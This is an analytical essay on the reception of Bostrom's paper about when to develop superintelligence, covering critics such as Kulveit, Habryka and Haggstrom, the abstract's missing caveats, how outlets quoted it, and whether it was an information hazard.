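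Bostrom also criticizes pauses more than haste. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and ends the abstract by warning that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He gives no similar list of ways that speeding AI up could backfire. Yet his advice requires developers to rush and then stop, and rushing could leave them in such a close race that none of them dares to stop.

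Two readers on opposite sides thought the argument largely reflected Bostrom's own views. Barnett suspected that Bostrom gave substantial weight to the person-affecting view, and welcomed it. Habryka was fairly confident that Bostrom considered the arguments strong reasons to accelerate in many cases, and offered another commenter a bet on it. Both may be right, since Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view could be part of a better view. But he had written earlier in the discussion that he wouldn't argue for the person-affecting view or endorse it all things considered. If he wanted readers to see the paper as an exercise, he didn't get that across to Barnett or Habryka.

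### Is it normal practice?

Bostrom's main defence was that philosophers routinely work out one position at a time, and that this position might deserve a place in a wider moral compromise.

A commenter who hadn't read the paper defended him on the same grounds, and argued that philosophers do this so often that they sometimes don't bother to say so. The commenter had asked the AI model Claude to list the paper's assumptions, and it had apparently done so correctly in four seconds. Habryka replied that if philosophers commonly write like this, it is bad practice. Another critic thought such an abstract might be normal in academic papers but was unacceptable in anything more practical.

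The convention that an author can explore a view without holding it works well when readers share it, as philosophers in a seminar do. But Bostrom was writing about a decision that companies and governments may soon face, and he posted the paper on a public forum that AI developers read. Many of those readers want to know what to do. An author needs to say more about how far the conclusions apply when the subject is more practical.

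Bostrom also asked Habryka whether he would condemn the earlier papers that focused mostly on the impersonal view, since governments are even further from acting on that view. Habryka said he liked them and thought they came closer to good decision-making. He also remembered Bostrom arguing for their moral assumptions instead of taking them for granted. So Habryka partly objects to the newer paper's view itself, and no change in presentation would satisfy him completely. Someone who thinks both views are extreme could reasonably ask for a warning on all of these papers.

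### Kulveit's prediction and Bostrom's answer

Jan Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper in a "motte-and-bailey" way. The name comes from a type of castle with a strong tower, the motte, beside a pleasant but exposed courtyard, the bailey. Someone argues this way when they make a bold claim until a critic challenges it, and then retreat to a modest claim that is easier to defend. Kulveit expected people to spread a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, along with the surgery metaphor and "swift to harbour". When challenged, they would fall back on a technically correct calculation with almost no relevance to policy. (He swapped the names of the two parts of the castle, but his meaning is clear.)

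Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other writing, and that he had "no comparative advantage in being an 'on message' communicator". He suspected that trying much harder to control his message would remove whatever value his work had.

His answer fits his long-standing dislike of second-guessing an audience. An author who worries about every possible misquotation may end up writing nothing interesting. But Bostrom could have made the limits clearer, without hiding or changing any of his conclusions, by repeating in a more prominent place what he had already written in the paper.

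Another commenter made a similar point, joking that they suspected one faction in Bostrom's imagined parliament of moral theories had staged a temporary coup. The whole parliament would probably have insisted on "at least a few more sentences" to reduce the risks. The commenter added that Bostrom had plenty of people around him who would gladly help, and that comparative advantage is a reason to trade with others, not an excuse for ignoring a danger.

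The table shows where readers of the LessWrong post meet each limit:

| Limit | Abstract | Note above the abstract | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | Yes, as a "person-affecting stance" | Only by implication | Yes |
| The impersonal analysis comes later, if at all | No | Yes | Yes, as future work |
| The best date overall depends on other factors | No | Yes | Yes |
| The analysis implies no policy by itself | No | No | Yes, near the end |

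The abstract matters most because people copy it. It includes only the first of these limits, and uses a technical term for it that many readers won't know. The note above the abstract helps people who read the post on LessWrong, but the PDF doesn't open with that note.

Three more sentences in the abstract would have fixed most of this. The first could say that the models count only the lives of people now alive and give no weight to humanity's survival. The second could show how much this matters with an example, such as the wait that grew from eight months to 11 years once people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The third could say that the paper recommends no policy. Bostrom could have added all three in about 60 words without changing his argument.

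One commenter wanted Bostrom to say prominently that most people would consider the paper's perspective "utterly sociopathic", called the omission dishonest, and hoped for an apology. That goes too far, because Bostrom didn't conceal the perspective, which he named in his abstract, and he has no duty to insult a view he finds worth studying. The same commenter later wrote that the content was fine and that the framing was the problem.

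### The half he left for later

Haggstrom calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If critics call his recommendations reckless, Bostrom can answer that they aren't his recommendations, only what follows from one perspective. Haggstrom admits that this exchange is hypothetical, but Bostrom gave Kulveit much the same answer on LessWrong.

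The label isn't entirely fair, because Bostrom stated the limit before anyone complained, and scholars have to limit their questions somehow. But Haggstrom's deeper point doesn't depend on Bostrom's motives. An author chooses what to publish now and what to postpone, and if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, a postponed analysis may come too late to influence anything. Bostrom warned that the impersonal analysis might never get done, so readers have to judge the first half as if it were the whole analysis.

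Another commenter wished Bostrom had started with the impersonal analysis, which they found much more plausible. They also asked whether an analysis that weighted each moral view appropriately would reach a similar conclusion. The paper doesn't answer that question, which is the most useful one for anyone making a decision. A third commenter, who had spoken to Bostrom about the paper, said he had deliberately avoided existential risk and planned to consider it at some point. This commenter thought the omission left the work fairly meaningless.

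Bostrom can reply that he published the impersonal half of the analysis first, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The new paper cites it in a footnote, along with Damon Binder's timing model, so anyone who reads the footnote can find the other side of the argument.

This answers the charge that he ignored future generations, but few policymakers will follow up a footnote. The 2003 paper also gives no waiting time to compare with the new ones. Binder's model does, and if the background risk of extinction is low, it can give a wait of 29 years where Bostrom's basic model gives eight months. Bostrom could have added a column of such waiting times to a table without having to finish a second paper before publishing the first.

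Publishing both halves together wouldn't have prevented every misuse, because people can misuse the impersonal view too. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He assumed the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, so a one in a hundred million chance of saving them all equals 100 million expected lives. A ruthless government could use this calculation to excuse terrible things. In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Haggstrom wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking it literally. He now says that this sentence applies even more strongly to the timing paper.

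### "Clear", "plausible" and no revision

Bostrom writes in the PDF that it "becomes clear" that an earlier launch raises life expectancy, but in the forum post he writes only that it "becomes plausible". The softer wording comes from a copy of the post from late July 2026 or later, so we can't tell whether he changed it in response to criticism or used different words from the start.

The softer word is an improvement, but Bostrom did not change the claims around it. In both texts, he finds it "clear" that comparisons to Russian roulette are misplaced. Two sentences after the claim about life expectancy, he adds that the conclusion holds even on highly pessimistic assumptions about the chance of disaster. By his simplest formula, the conclusion fails for a launch today once the risk exceeds 97%, and some of the pessimists he cites think doom is almost certain.

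Bostrom promises in the post to link to a future revised version. On 21 July 2026, more than five months after publication, the post was still labeled "version 1.0" and still warned that the impersonal analysis might never get done. The wrong entry in the first table of waiting times also remained, although a reader had pointed it out in the comments.

This weakens one of the best arguments for publishing, that readers will find mistakes. They found this one, but later readers benefit only if they scroll through a long discussion or the author corrects the text. An author who publishes a draft on a sensitive subject should plan to revise it soon, especially when the mistake understates a recommended wait by more than half.

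### How people have quoted it

Two early examples partly confirm Kulveit's prediction. The economics blog Marginal Revolution printed Bostrom's whole abstract without comment. Its readers saw the person-affecting stance, the late pause and the warning about bad pauses, but they didn't learn that Bostrom had left out the impersonal analysis or that he drew no policy conclusion, because neither limit is in the abstract.

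Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a magazine article published eight days after the paper, has "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth" in its headline and describes the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration". It opens by contrasting the paper with the precaution of *Superintelligence*, calls the change a "striking evolution in his thinking", and then gives the surgery comparison. So the phrases Kulveit expected to spread did spread, and the article presents the argument as Bostrom's new position. But it also gives the paper's full subtitle, and "cautious acceleration" is a reasonable description of going fast and then pausing.

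Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already summarised the paper fairly in his newsletter, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". The argument had therefore reached the leadership of a major developer within a week, but this doesn't show that anyone there changed their plans because of it.

Other readers kept the paper's caveats when they shared it. A LessWrong user who linked to the paper the morning after it came out told people that Bostrom didn't think it implied any specific policy. The user expected AI to produce very promising medical results before superintelligence arrives, and thought these could start a public debate about rushing ahead that Bostrom's analysis might help guide. The user added that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy and that old politicians have an extra incentive to hurry. Bostrom's models support that worry, since in them people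 with little time left have the strongest reasons to want an early launch.

Critics simplified the paper too. Haggstrom reports Bostrom's person-affecting limit in full but never mentions the late pause, which is half of the slogan. He also writes that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's tables of waiting times, this happens only in the basic model and only if safety work achieves nothing. With safety progress of just 0.1% a year, the best wait at that risk is almost 17 years. One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong complained that people attacking the paper on Twitter hadn't mentioned its simplifying assumptions, but later accepted that some of the backlash was justified.

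These examples show how a few people described the paper, but they don't show that it changed what anyone did. Better evidence of misuse would be a company citing it to resist a safety rule, or an official using it to reject a pause.

In his one specific prediction, Haggstrom feared that Amodei, whom he considered strongly motivated to press ahead, would read the paper and become more reckless. Seven months after the paper appeared, Amodei did the opposite and publicly argued for slowing the development of AI. He gave other reasons for this, and he might have argued for it sooner if the paper had never existed, so his position doesn't show what effect the paper had.

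### Was it an information hazard?

Neither Haggstrom nor the commenters on Bostrom's post used the term "information hazard" for the paper. The term covers harm from true information, so it fits some of their complaints better than others. It fits Kulveit's well, because he expected people to misuse a calculation he thought was technically correct. It doesn't fit Habryka's, because he thought the paper would argue people into a grave mistake, and the remedy for a false or misleading argument is to correct it.

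Bostrom's own theory suggests that true but partial information can be easily remedied by supplying more information. Here that means adding the extra sentences in the abstract and the comparison with the impersonal view. Withholding the paper would have lost the benefits of public criticism, and the basic argument would still have been available elsewhere.

The theory of the unilateralist's curse gives an author a reason to consult others before publishing something risky. In the PDF of his paper, Bostrom thanks ten people for their comments, including Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked on existential risk, and Anders Sandberg, a co-author of his work on the curse. But the acknowledgement doesn't show that he asked them whether to publish the paper, or that they agreed he should.

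Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on whether readers remember the pause. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the final 1.3-year pause cuts the risk from 29.5% to 15.4%. That prevents about 1.1 billion expected deaths among people now alive, while about 80 million die of ordinary causes during the wait. Reaching AGI a month sooner, with the same pause, would add about 11 million expected deaths and save about four million. On these numbers, causing or preventing the pause matters more than a hundred times as much as reaching AGI a month sooner.

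If the paper makes a late pause even slightly more likely, that benefit could easily outweigh the harm from some added haste. But if people use its long list of dangers to argue against pausing at all, that could do far more harm than the paper's enthusiasm for speed. A heading like Clark's includes only half of the advice in the slogan.
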